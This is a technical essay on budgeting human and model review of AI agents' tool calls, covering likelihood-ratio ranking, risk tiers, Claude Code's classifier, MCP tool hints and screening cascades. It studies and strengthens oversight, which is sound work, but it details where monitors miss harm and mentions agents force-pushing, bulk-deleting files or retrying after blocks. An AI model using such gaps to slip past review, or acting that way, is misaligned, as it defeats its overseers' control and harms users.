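Statisticians reached a similar rule from the theory of testing. Let *h*(*x*) be the share of harmful actions that have some set of features *x*, and *g*(*x*) the share of harmless actions that have them. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all tests that flag no more than a given share of harmless cases, the one with the highest recall flags a case when

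*h*(*x*) / *g*(*x*) > *t*,

where the cutoff *t* is just low enough to use up the allowance. The ratio on the left is called the likelihood ratio.

In the fleet, irreversible or external actions make up 18.5% of harmful calls and 1% of harmless ones, a ratio of about 19. The ratio is 5.6 for shell commands and web requests, 0.9 for edits and 0.2 for reads. The defender should review calls in this order, from the highest ratio to the lowest, to find as many harmful calls as possible for a given number of reviews spent on harmless ones.

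The order is the same as a ranking by *p*, because the two quantities rise together. If *b* is the base rate, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *h*(*x*) / *g*(*x*).

The lemma is thus the knapsack rule for a defender who treats all harmful actions as equally bad. When some do more harm than others, multiplying *p* by *L* restores the ranking by harm prevented.

Hua and co-authors (2025) studied how to combine monitors under an average budget. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls. For any miss rate the defender will tolerate, a test on the likelihood ratio gives the fewest false blocks. No combination of monitors can do better unless the defender gives them more information.

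Ray's result assumes that the gate has no effect on what the agent proposes next. In practice a blocked agent often tries something else, and test scores from sessions without a gate may then be a poor guide to the best setting. Suppose that after each block the agent makes another equally harmful attempt half the time, and that the monitor catches 80% of those as well. The chance *q* that the harm eventually happens satisfies

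*q* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × *q*, which gives *q* = 1/3.

Recall is then effectively 67%, and the fleet's 10,000 reviews prevent 513 units instead of 616.

### Reviewing each tier fully or not at all

Risk-tiered sampling groups actions by risk and sets one review rate for each group, or tier, with higher rates for riskier tiers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and having people review those that are irreversible, external or new.

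For this fleet, turning the advice into a sliding scale, as many people would, prevents less harm than the ranked plan. The defender might review all irreversible or external actions, half the shell commands and web requests, a fifth of the edits and 500 of the reads. This uses exactly 10,000 reviews and prevents 511 units of harm, 105 fewer than the ranked plan.

If accidents are the only threat, the best plan is to review either all or none of the actions in each tier, with at most one exception. If reviewing a shell command prevents more loss than reviewing an edit, that holds for the 9,000th shell command as well as the first, so the defender should review all the shell commands before any edits. The exception is the tier in which the defender runs out of reviews. With 5,000 reviews, the defender can cover all 1,000 irreversible or external actions and 4,000 (44%) of the 9,000 shell commands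 and web requests. With 10,000 reviews, there is no exception because the defender can cover exactly the top two tiers.

Choosing those 4,000 at random ignores any information that distinguishes one shell command from another. Suppose a score that takes little compute picks out 3,000 commands and requests that account for 80% of the tier's harm. The defender can then split the tier in two and review the riskier part first. The same 5,000 reviews now prevent 580 units of harm instead of 496, nearly as much as 10,000 reviews prevented before the split.

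The top tier can also exceed the review budget. If irreversible or external actions rose to 12,000 a day at the same risk, the ranking would leave 2,000 of them unreviewed, and reviewing each would have prevented 0.4 units of harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to set a maximum review load for each reviewer and tier. When the load exceeds that limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

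### How wrong the estimates can be

No defender knows *p* and *L* as precisely as they appear in the fleet's table. People disagree even about which actions are risky. Turan had a language model judge the same 125 actions, most of them chosen to be difficult, in the roles of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these imitations.

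Risk scores can't replace estimates of loss, because they need not be proportional to losses. When Anthropic had Claude rate its sample of tool calls for risk from 1 to 10, deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 and sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7. A broken release can easily cost a thousand times as much as a wrong reminder, so multiplying *p* by these scores would badly undervalue reviews of releases. Park and colleagues likewise note that their own ranking measures expected benefit only if the risk estimates match real frequencies and the severity scale is proportional to real losses.

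The estimates only need to put actions in the right order, and the gaps between tiers are often wide. For example, reviewing a shell command in the fleet prevents 30 times as much loss as reviewing a project edit. If the other figures are right, edits should rank higher only if the defender has underestimated their value more than 30-fold. But errors in opposite directions multiply, so underestimating edits tenfold and overestimating shell commands fourfold would reverse the order.

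Ranking actions in the wrong order doesn't always make reviews much less effective. If edits were 40 times as harmful as the table lists, the best use of 10,000 reviews would be to check all the irreversible or external actions and 9,000 edits, which would prevent 688 units of loss. The original plan would still prevent 616. The remaining harm is a greater worry, because edits would cause 800 units of loss a day and the original plan would review none of them.

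### Reasons to review part of a tier

A defender who can't tell which of two tiers deserves the reviews may want to split the reviews between them. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Charles Manski (2009) recommends this approach for policies whose effects are uncertain, using the minimax-regret criterion. This criterion picks the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much less a plan achieves than the best plan would have.

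Suppose the fleet's defender trusts the figure for shell commands, 0.024 units per review, but thinks a review of an edit could prevent anything from 0.0008 to 0.04. After covering the irreversible or external actions, the defender has 9,000 reviews left. Manski's formula gives the share that should go to edits:

(highest value − known value) / (highest value − lowest value) = (0.04 − 0.024) / (0.04 − 0.0008) = 41%.

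With this split, regret is at most about 85 units a day, compared with up to 144 from reviewing only shell commands and up to 209 from reviewing only edits.

The criterion ignores how likely the extremes are. A defender who assigns a 10% chance to the highest value and a 90% chance to the lowest would value a review of an edit at about 0.005 units and keep all 9,000 reviews on shell commands. Moving 41% of them because of an unlikely possibility seems excessive when the defender has even a rough idea of the odds. Dividing the reviews can also be wasteful if each tier needs separate set-up, and Manski's *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008) makes an exception for large fixed costs.

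A better reason to review a few edits is to check the estimates used in the ranking. If the defender never reviews a tier, a wrong estimate for it can go uncorrected for months. Moving 200 reviews a day from shell commands to randomly chosen edits adds less than 5 units of harm across the fleet. If one edit in 2,000 is harmful, those reviews find a harmful one about every twelve days. If the true rate is 30 times higher, they find two or three a day, and the defender soon knows to change the ranking. The defender can use these reviews to estimate how often edits are harmful, but usually needs an investigation to find out how much harm one does.

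Partial review also makes sense when a harmful session offers several chances to catch it. Suppose ten calls in the session would each give the problem away, and the defender reviews a random share *x* of them with recall *r*. If the monitor's misses are independent, the chance of catching the session at least once is

1 − (1 − *rx*)¹⁰.

With 80% recall, reviewing 10% of the calls catches 57% of such sessions, and reviewing half catches 99%. Reviewing the other half adds almost nothing, so the defender should use that capacity elsewhere. Misses are rarely independent, because a monitor that misses one call may miss the next for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the monitor detects the problem either in every call or in none, reviewing 10% catches 52% of the sessions and reviewing half catches 80%, about as many as reviewing everything. All these figures assume that a catch late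 in the session still prevents the harm.

An opponent who avoids reviewed actions is a further reason to review something in every tier.

### Harm spread over a sequence

Some harm comes from a combination of calls. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches a database, reads emails containing personal details, saves the data to a working file and sends the summary, along with the raw customer records, through an outside email service. Each step looks reasonable, and a monitor that judged the calls one at a time would probably approve them all. Anthropic's risk ratings can't show this kind of harm because the company had to rate each call in isolation.

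A ranking of calls can still account for this if *p* depends on what the session has already done. An email is much more likely to leak something after the agent has read customer records. The fleet's defender already reviews every external message, so showing the monitor the earlier calls would be enough in this example.

Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that tracks three things during a session: the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. From past sessions, they estimated how often agents with each combination of these went on to commit a violation within a few steps, and the monitor intervenes when that chance is too high. In 72 simulated test sessions, it caught 36 of 38 violations and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe sessions. A language model judging each tool call separately caught 20 violations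 and raised 13 false alarms.

This comparison probably overstates how well the tracking works. The same rules that the monitor uses also labelled most of the steps, and they can count an email as a violation even if the agent removed the private details first. The type of task also predicted violations very well. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at the agent's actions, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations (97%) across all 357 sessions, with false alarms in 12% of the safe sessions, about the same as the monitor achieved.

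Other researchers have begun to test monitors on whole sessions. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) names two benchmarks, TraceSafe and ATBench, that include risks emerging over several steps. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, also tested whether models intervene at the right moment. In each of their 1,139 simulated sessions, they marked the first sign of danger and the step that would make the harm irreversible. In one session, the agent learns that its files are critical, then later skips a confirmation and deletes them in bulk. GPT-4o, the best of 16 models, stopped 41% of the sessions between those two points while naming the right kind of risk. It stopped 31% before there was any sign of danger, and less than 1% too late. GPT-4o is an old model and current ones may do better, but these results suggest that false alarms are the main problem with asking a monitor to anticipate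 harm.

Some sequences of actions can be checked without a model. Ray gives the example of a daily limit on how much money an agent may transfer to any one recipient. A program keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any transfer that would exceed the limit, even if every transfer is small. The same method can limit how many files an agent deletes or how many records it exports.

Someone has to review the session to catch sequences that no counter can describe, such as a series of edits that together weaken a login check. At the prices used earlier, reading a 49-call session once costs about as much as 13 advance reviews that each include the whole session so far. If the defender gives up 13 reviews of shell commands to review the session, the session review has to prevent more than about 0.32 units of loss to be worthwhile. At 80% recall, it just reaches that level if the session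 has a 1% chance of causing 40 units of harm that would otherwise go undetected and can still be prevented. Few sessions are likely to be that risky, so the defender has to rank sessions as well as calls, for example by first reviewing those in which the agent changed security-related code several times.

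## Sorting actions by the tool they use

To rank tool calls by the harm a review prevents, a defender must estimate each call's risk before anyone reviews it. The estimate that takes the least compute is based on which tool the agent is calling. A program can look up the tool in a list and assign the call to a risk tier without running a model.

### Four questions about a tool

A reviewer can sort most tools by asking whether the tool changes anything or only reads, whether someone can undo the change, whether the tool reaches outside the project (for example, to a shared server or the internet), and whose credentials it uses. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly rates each tool as low, medium or high risk by reversibility, level of access and financial impact, according to *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, which summarises the guide.

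The table answers the questions for five calls from the login session.

| Call | Changes anything? | Can someone undo it? | Reaches outside the project? | Whose credentials? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the login code | No | Nothing to undo | No | None |
| Fetch the library's web page | No | Nothing to undo | Yes | None |
| Change two lines of the login code | Yes | Yes, through version control | No | None |
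| Run the tests | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | Depends on the tests | The developer's |
| Delete the shared branches | Yes | Only if someone kept a copy | Yes | The developer's |

Review can wait until after an action only if the action can be undone, which depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Version control can restore only committed work, so an agent that discards uncommitted work destroys it. Anthropic has Claude Code check for uncommitted work before running a command that would discard it, and show the result to the classifier.

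Someone also has to notice the damage and undo it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested YoloFS, a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets the agent reverse those changes. In 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking command also destroyed a file, the agent reversed changes in 66. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

The question about credentials helps separate the agent's own property from other people's. Claude Code's default rules let an agent delete jobs it started earlier in the session, but not a database it didn't create and the user didn't name. An agent may also send a password from the project's settings to the service the password is for, but may not use the identity of the machine it runs on. An agent can use the same tool for a permitted action and a forbidden one, so a classifier has to apply these rules.

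### Claude Code's three tiers

Anthropic's auto mode sorts calls mainly by tool. Its first tier allows a fixed list of tools that can't modify anything, such as those for reading files, searching text and navigating code. It also applies narrow rules written by the user, such as permission to run a code formatter.

The second tier covers edits to files inside the project. These skip the classifier because version control makes them reviewable and because checking every change would delay routine coding. A two-stage classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, third-party tools, file operations elsewhere on the machine and delegation to other agents.

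In the invented fleet, these rules would let through the 70,000 reads and 20,000 edits and send the other 10,000 calls to the classifier, the same 10,000 that the ranked plan reviews. The two sets match partly because the fleet's four kinds of action are divided in much the same way as the rules. At two seconds a check, the agents would spend 50 fewer hours a day waiting than if every call were checked. The classifier's input is also shorter, because Anthropic leaves read-only lookups out of the transcript.

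Anthropic's current documentation lists exceptions for calls that are riskier than usual for their tool. Claude Code asks the user the first time an agent uses the file tools to read outside the project. Edits to protected files go to the classifier even if a user's rule allows them. The protected files include the version-control system's own data, the settings of build tools, the scripts that run whenever someone opens a terminal, and Claude Code's own configuration. No permission rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognises as deleting the user's home directory or the root of the file system. In a terminal session, Claude Code asks the user about such a command and refuses it if two minutes pass without an answer.

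Users' rules could undermine the tiers. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. For 5% of users, the rule allowed any command, and for another 43% it allowed everything run through a particular programming language, which is nearly as broad. If those rules stayed in force, the classifier would never check the most dangerous commands from almost half of the users.

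Auto mode therefore suspends these broad rules when the user enters it and restores them when the user leaves. It does the same with rules that allow package managers to run scripts or the agent to start other agents. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete. The narrow rules that remain can also let through a command with a destructive argument that the user didn't foresee. To prevent this, Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this adds delay and classifier calls.

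### Scoring the tool and its arguments

A numerical score can separate tools more finely and account for a call's arguments, which are the details the agent fills in, such as an amount or a recipient. *FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) describes such a score for agents that work in finance. The researchers set each tool's prior risk by hand at 0.10, 0.30, 0.55 or 0.80, with lower values for tools that only read than for tools that make important changes.

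Four other checks look at the call and what came before it:

- An argument on a list of dangerous values scores 0.85.
- Unusual arguments score 0.40 for a large amount, 0.35 for text typical of an injection and 0.25 for a high-risk product, added together up to a limit of 0.70.
- Warning signs in the material the agent has already read score up to 0.70.
- A suspicious order of calls scores up to 0.60, for example when the agent makes an important change without verifying anything first.

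The call's risk is the highest of the five numbers. Suppose an agent proposes to pay a large sum for a high-risk product without first verifying the customer. The payment tool has a prior of 0.55. The amount and the product together score 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65, the missing verification scores 0.60, and the other two checks find nothing. Then

risk = max(0.55, 0, 0.65, 0, 0.60) = 0.65.

Because the formula takes the maximum, a dangerous tool keeps its high score however innocent its arguments look. One bad argument is also enough to raise a harmless tool's score. The drawback is that three simultaneous warnings raise the score no more than the worst of them would alone.

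FinHarness also scores the user's request, and uses that score for a call if it is higher than the call's own. It then adds up the scores of the last five calls. If the total is above 1.0, a stronger model judges the call, and otherwise a cheaper model does. With the paper's weights, a request for this payment scores 0.46, so any lookup the agent makes for it also counts as at least 0.46. Two lookups and the payment add up to 1.57, so the payment goes to the stronger model.

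Jia and colleagues tested the system on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate cases.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate cases approved | Calls judged by the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added monitoring | 38.3% | 41.1% | None |
| Cheaper model judges every call | 26.2% | 35.5% | None |
| Stronger model judges every call | 17.8% | 36.4% | All |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% | 20% |
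| FinHarness, stronger model only | 8.4% | 37.4% | All |

FinHarness did about as well as having the stronger model judge every call, with a gap of 2.8 points, or three cases, and it used that model for only a fifth of its calls. Sending every call to the stronger model within FinHarness cut successful attacks by nearly half, but took 646 calls to that model instead of 138. Both judges were old models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

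It is less clear that the score sends the right calls to the stronger model. FinHarness sent that model 20.3% of the calls in legitimate cases and 19.8% of those in attacks. Ordinary business calls can also add up to more than the threshold, since five calls at 0.22 each total 1.10. The score may still have selected the worst calls within each attack, but these percentages don't measure that. Some of the improvement probably came from another feature, which gives the agent and the judge a list of the warning signs detected by the rules. The agent itself refused 32 attacks under FinHarness, compared with 9 when the cheaper model judged every call.

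The tool priors also offer little protection for tools that aren't on the list. On a second benchmark, Jia and colleagues gave unlisted tools a prior of 0.04 to avoid tailoring the scores to the test. In the planted-instruction cases they examined there, the rules had little effect, and catching the attacks depended on the judging model. In real use, a defender should give unknown tools a prior near the top of the scale.

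### Labels supplied by the tool's author

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a program called a server offers tools to the application that runs the agent. The server can attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the standard, a tool with no hints counts as one that makes destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly, and deals with the outside world.

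The fleet's figures show why caution is the better default. Suppose half of its irreversible or external actions come from a tool wrongly labelled as read-only. If nobody reviews those 500 calls, the fleet loses another 200 units a day. If the defender instead mistakes 500 harmless reads for dangerous actions and reviews them in place of shell commands, the fleet loses only another 12 units.

An author's hint that a tool is read-only is weak evidence of safety because a dishonest author can write the same hint as an honest one. The hint should lower the estimated risk only if harmful tools carry it less often than harmless ones, and someone who builds a tool to steal data will probably label it read-only. A destructive hint is more believable, since a dishonest author has little reason to invite extra checks. A defender can therefore let anyone's hint raise a tool's tier, but let only a trusted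 author's hint lower it. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, is stricter and advises against basing any decision about using a tool on an untrusted server's hints.

Honest authors often leave the hints out or fill them in without much thought. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from a public registry and got 195 to run. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints, and each server had hints on either all of its tools or none. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports that 39.9% of 98,291 tools on remote servers had an identical set of four hints. This suggests that many authors copied the hints instead of assessing each tool. Longer descriptions can be wrong too, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) documents tools whose code doesn't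 match their descriptions.

Even a correct destructive hint protects the user only if the application responds to it by asking for confirmation, as *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) points out. The need for such checks is probably growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, in which the share of use going to tools that directly change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

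### Why a tool's name is a poor guide

A shell can read, edit, delete and send files, so it can do the work of most other tools. A shell command may also show little about what it will do. An edit shows the change it will make, but a command to rebuild a project runs whatever instructions the project contains. Wu and colleagues give an example in which the same command removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

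The same command can be safe or harmful depending on the code it runs. To measure how difficult this makes approval decisions, one study paired each of 102 dangerous tasks with a harmless version that used the same request and command but ran safe code. When the model responsible for approving commands was given only the conversation, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated environment and gave the model a short report of its effects before it decided whether to keep the changes. False blocks fell to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. This took about half a second for each command the model allowed, but it doesn't work for actions that can't be undone after a trial run, such as sending an email.

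The same tool call can also be acceptable on one target and harmful on another, as with the scans in Caldwell and colleagues' penetration tests. Sending code to a public repository may leak it, even if sending it to the team's private repository is routine. Anthropic therefore has Claude Code check whether the destination is public, private or trusted before sending code.

Read actions don't change anything, but they can bring hostile text into the agent's context. Anthropic lets file reads run without the classifier, then scans the output and warns the agent if it looks like a prompt injection. The risk of a read also depends on the other tools in the session. Searching a user's emails is much more dangerous if the agent can also send messages to strangers. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate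 externally. A tier list can account for this by moving external actions up a tier once the agent has read untrusted material in that session.

Edits can have delayed effects. For example, a change to a build script does nothing until someone runs the script, perhaps days later and with wider permissions than the agent had. If the defender doesn't review such edits, the command that runs the script needs review.

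The defender can reduce some of these problems by sorting actions according to the boundary they cross instead of the tool they use. By default, OpenAI's Codex reviews only requests to leave its sandbox, so it doesn't have to predict what a shell command will do inside. But Wu and colleagues note that this leaves damage within the agent's own workspace unreviewed.

### What tool-based rules do well

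Rules based on the tool are fast. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker with 170 rules, whose core check takes less than a millisecond. At one millisecond each, checking the fleet's 100,000 daily calls would take 100 seconds. The approving model in Wu and colleagues' tests typically took 3.2 seconds, so checking the same calls would take 89 hours.

Permission rules are also predictable. Anthropic stresses that the Claude Code program enforces them, not the model, so an agent can't get past them by arguing. An instruction typed into the conversation, such as "don't push", is less dependable than a written rule that forbids the action. The classifier applies the instruction, but it can be lost when the program condenses a long conversation, while the written rule stays in force.

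A person can find and correct a faulty rule, and Yang's checker helps by listing the rules behind each verdict. If part of the checker fails, it sends the action for review instead of allowing it, which Yang confirms with 13 automated tests. The checker gave the intended verdict in 95% of 300 scenarios, but this probably overstates its accuracy because Yang developed both the rules and the scenarios.

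### Writing, testing and revising a tier list

A defender can build a list in six steps.

1. List every tool the agents can call and the credentials it uses. Answer the four questions from the tool's code or a trial run, and don't rely on its description.
2. Put unknown tools in the highest tier. Divide tools that can do many things, for example by giving the command that runs the tests its own entry.
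3. Work out what each exemption costs. Suppose test runs make up 3,000 of the fleet's 9,000 shell commands and web requests and cause 5% of that tier's loss. Exempting them gives up 10.8 units of prevented loss. The freed reviews would prevent only 2.4 units if spent on edits, so the exemption makes sense only if saving 100 minutes of waiting is worth the other 8.4 units.
4. Run past calls through the list before using it. Check that the number needing review fits the budget, and examine every known harmful call that would have escaped review. Include pairs of calls that differ only in their target, and test what happens when the classifier is unavailable.
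5. Keep the list where agents can't edit it. Anthropic ignores classifier settings stored in the project folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permissions. Print the rules actually in force as well, since in Claude Code a user who writes a new list without including the defaults discards the built-in rules in that section.
6. Revise the list when a tool changes, after an incident, or when the same false alarm keeps returning. Keep reviewing a few random calls from the exempt tiers too.

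## Screening every action cheaply and escalating a few

A tier list treats all shell commands alike, although most are harmless and a few could destroy a database. A screen can distinguish some of them. It is a first check that costs little to run, looks at every call, lets most through and escalates the rest to a monitor that costs more. A cascade is a series of monitors in which each one checks only the calls that the previous one escalated.

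### What a cascade costs and what it catches

Let *c*₁ be the cost of screening one action, *c*₂ the cost of a full review, and *e* the share of actions that the screen escalates. Then

cost per action = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂.

If screening an action takes 1% as much capacity as a full review, and the screen escalates 9% of actions, the average action uses 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 of a full review. Monitoring 100,000 calls this way would use all 10,000 full reviews available for the fleet.

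When harm is rare, the escalated share depends almost entirely on harmless actions. With base rate *p*, and a screen that has recall *r*₁ and false positive rate *f*₁,

*e* = *p* *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) *f*₁.

If one call in 1,000 is harmful, a screen with 90% recall and an 8.5% false positive rate escalates 8.6% of calls, and about one in 95 of those is harmful. Because nearly all escalated calls are harmless, a defender can forecast the review workload from a few days of ordinary traffic without knowing how common harm is.

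The cascade stops a harmful action only if every stage flags it. If the reviewer flags a share *r*₂ of the harmful actions that reach it, then

recall of the cascade = *r*₁ × *r*₂.

If a screen catches 90% of harmful actions and a reviewer working alone would catch 80%, using the screen to decide what the reviewer sees catches 72%, assuming the two miss actions independently. Even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise the total above 90%, because the reviewer never sees the actions the screen clears. If the reviewer would also have missed everything the screen misses, the two together catch 80%, the same as the reviewer alone. If their misses never overlap, they catch 70%.

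The design is attractive because false positive rates multiply in the same way. If the screen escalates 8% of harmless calls and the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of those, the cascade wrongly flags only 0.4% of harmless calls. It makes sense to tune the screen to flag too much, because wrongly flagging a harmless call uses up one review, while missing a harmful call leaves the defender with all the damage it causes.

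### A screen for the fleet

Suppose the fleet's defender uses this screen, which has 90% recall and an 8.5% false positive rate on every kind of action and takes 1% of the resources of a full review. The reviewer still catches 80% of the harmful calls it reviews. The table includes the resources used for screening.

| Plan | Cost, in full reviews a day | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No screen: review all shell commands, web requests, and irreversible or external actions | 10,000 | 616 |
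| Screen all 100,000 calls and review what the screen flags | 9,544 | 574 |
| Screen only the 10,000 shell commands, web requests, and irreversible or external actions | 980 | 554 |
| Review every irreversible or external action, and screen only the shell commands and web requests | 1,877 | 594 |

Screening every action does worse than the ranked plan it would replace. Most of its reviews go to false alarms about reads and edits, which cause little loss, and the screen misses a tenth of the dangerous calls that the ranked plan would have reviewed. When used only within the risky tiers, the same screen achieves 90% of the ranked plan's benefit at a tenth of the cost.

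Sending the most dangerous tier, irreversible or external actions, straight to the reviewer is better still. This uses one review per action, but the screen can't wrongly clear any of them. The defender then has 8,123 reviews left. Screening project edits as well would use about 1,900 of these and prevent another 14 units of loss. Using the rest to review shell commands that the screen had cleared would prevent 16 more, for a total of 625, slightly more than the ranked plan. In this fleet, the screen mainly saves money and catches little additional harm.

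The ranking rule also helps set the screen's cutoff. Suppose a lower cutoff raises recall from 90% to 95% but doubles the false positive rate to 17%. On the 10,000 riskiest calls, the lower cutoff adds about 850 reviews and prevents 31 more units of loss, or 0.036 units per extra review. An unscreened review of a shell command prevents 0.024 units, so the extra reviews are a good use of review capacity.

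### Two stages with the same model

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is a two-stage cascade that uses the same model for both stages. The first stage is a fast filter, in which the model is instructed to err towards blocking and outputs a single token, yes or no. If the token is yes, the model reads the same input again, this time with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Anthropic tested the fast filter and the full pipeline on three sets of actions.

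| | Harmless calls blocked, from 10,000 real calls | Misses among 52 real overeager actions | Misses among 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then careful reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The model therefore reasons at length about only one harmless call in twelve. That reasoning clears 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it also clears about 11% of the real overeager actions the filter caught and 4% of the synthetic leaks.

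The percentages for the real actions are less certain than those for the synthetic ones, because both the 17% and the filter's 6.6% come from only 52 cases. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs to get 6.6%. The filter's true miss rate could be from about 2% to 18%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harm that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on that kind.

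The second stage reasons for longer but loses recall, perhaps because longer reasoning gives the classifier more chances to find something that resembles permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to a forced overwrite of the shared history. Anthropic tried to correct such errors by changing the instructions, but every fix made the classifier worse overall.

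The value of the second stage depends on how much worse a missed harmful call is than a false block. If 100 of 100,000 calls were harmful, the fast filter alone would catch 93 of them and block about 8,500 harmless calls. Adding the reasoning stage would let through ten more harmful calls but avoid about 8,100 false blocks, or roughly 780 for each extra miss. That ratio depends on five or six actions out of 52, so it could easily be half or twice as large.

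If a false block wastes a minute while the agent finds another way, 780 of them waste 13 hours. The reasoning stage is therefore worth using when the mistakes it lets through would take an afternoon to repair, but not when one could delete a customer database. A defender could keep it for most calls and send the most dangerous calls that the filter flags straight to a person. Using the filter alone for every call would be impractical, because it blocks 8.5% of harmless calls and the average session would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 refusals after about 235 of them.

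Escalating one call in twelve saves much less than eleven-twelfths of the compute, because both stages have to read the session. Suppose the input is 10,000 tokens long, the reasoning takes 500 tokens, and an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Reasoning about every call would then cost as much as 12,500 input tokens per call. Putting the fast filter first reduces that only to about 10,300, even if the second stage reads stored text at a tenth of the price. If the provider has also stored nearly all of the input from the check on the previous call, the cost is about 3,500 without the filter and 1,300 with it. In either case the filter reduces the average delay, because most calls skip the reasoning, which a model produces one token at a time.

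Two monitors can also be arranged so that either one alone can stop an attack. Anthropic pairs its classifier with its prompt-injection scan this way. If the scan missed 20% of attacks and the classifier missed 10%, and their misses were independent, 2% would get past both. In practice the protection is weaker, because the agent may ignore the scan's warning. The drawback is that the two monitors' false alarms add up, whereas a cascade reduces them.

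### Fixed rules as a screen

Screening with fixed rules avoids the cost of having a model read the session. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, measured how much this saves and how much it reduces accuracy. They had language models write thousands of coding sessions based on 127 patterns of real security incidents, such as an agent copying keys to an outside address while moving data. They marked the first step in each harmful session where the agent did something it shouldn't.

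Their cascade first scores each step with 847 text patterns, which produce a confidence between 0 and 1 that the step is harmful. It flags steps at 0.80 or above, clears those at 0.40 or below, and sends the rest to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The patterns settled 74.2% of steps and the model judged the other 25.8%, which cut the cost per 1,000 steps from 30 cents to about 8. The escalated share rose only slightly, from 25.1% when 1% of the sessions were harmful to 26.9% when 20% were, as one would expect if most escalated steps are harmless.

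Felicia and colleagues measured accuracy on 216 other sessions, half of them harmful, from incident patterns they hadn't used to develop the rules. A flag counts as timely here if it comes at the first harmful step or within the next three.

| Monitor | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Harmful sessions flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 20% |
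| Rules, then the model for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% | 30% |
| Model judges every step | 95.4% | 5.6% | 85% |

The cascade flagged fewer harmful sessions than either the rules or the model did alone. When the rules cleared a harmful step, the cascade did not send it to the model. When the rules were inconclusive, the model sometimes cleared a session that the rules alone would have flagged. The cascade's overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 95% for the model on its own.

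Many of the cascade's false alarms in StepShield arise because the rules can flag a step without sending it to the model, so their high-confidence mistakes go uncorrected. Claude Code's classifier avoids this design. If the rules could only clear steps, and every other step went to the model, the cascade would flag a session only when the model did. Its false-alarm rate could then hardly exceed the model's own 5.6%, though more steps would be escalated. Recall would still suffer when the rules wrongly cleared a step.

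The rules also flagged steps at the wrong time. On average, their first flag came five steps before the agent did anything harmful, and they were no more likely to flag a session in time than a monitor that flagged every session at a random step. Much of the 86.1% recall therefore comes from false alarms in sessions that later happened to turn harmful. Felicia and colleagues conclude that text patterns are unsuited to overseeing agents in real time. That is a fair judgement on using patterns to recognise intent, but it is too broad if it covers rules that only clear a narrow list of safe actions, as Claude Code's do.

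The saving is also too small to justify the loss of accuracy. At these prices, having GPT-4.1-mini judge all of the fleet's 100,000 calls would cost $30 a day, and the cascade would save $22 of that. If sessions averaged 13 calls, close to the average in StepShield, the fleet would run about 7,700 sessions a day, and the cascade would wrongly flag some 3,000 more of them than GPT-4.1-mini would. Reviewing the extra false alarms at one minute each would take 50 hours of work a day. A rule-based screen makes more sense in front of an expensive reviewer such as Claude Opus 4, which cost $15 per 1,000 steps in the same study, 50 times as much as GPT-4.1-mini.

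The size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. The rules did better than the model on a larger set of 1,278 sessions, wrongly flagging 18.6% of harmless sessions compared with the model's 36.4%. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had developed the rules on the same incident patterns as the larger set. That explains why the rules did so well there, but it does less to explain why the model's false alarms rose sixfold.

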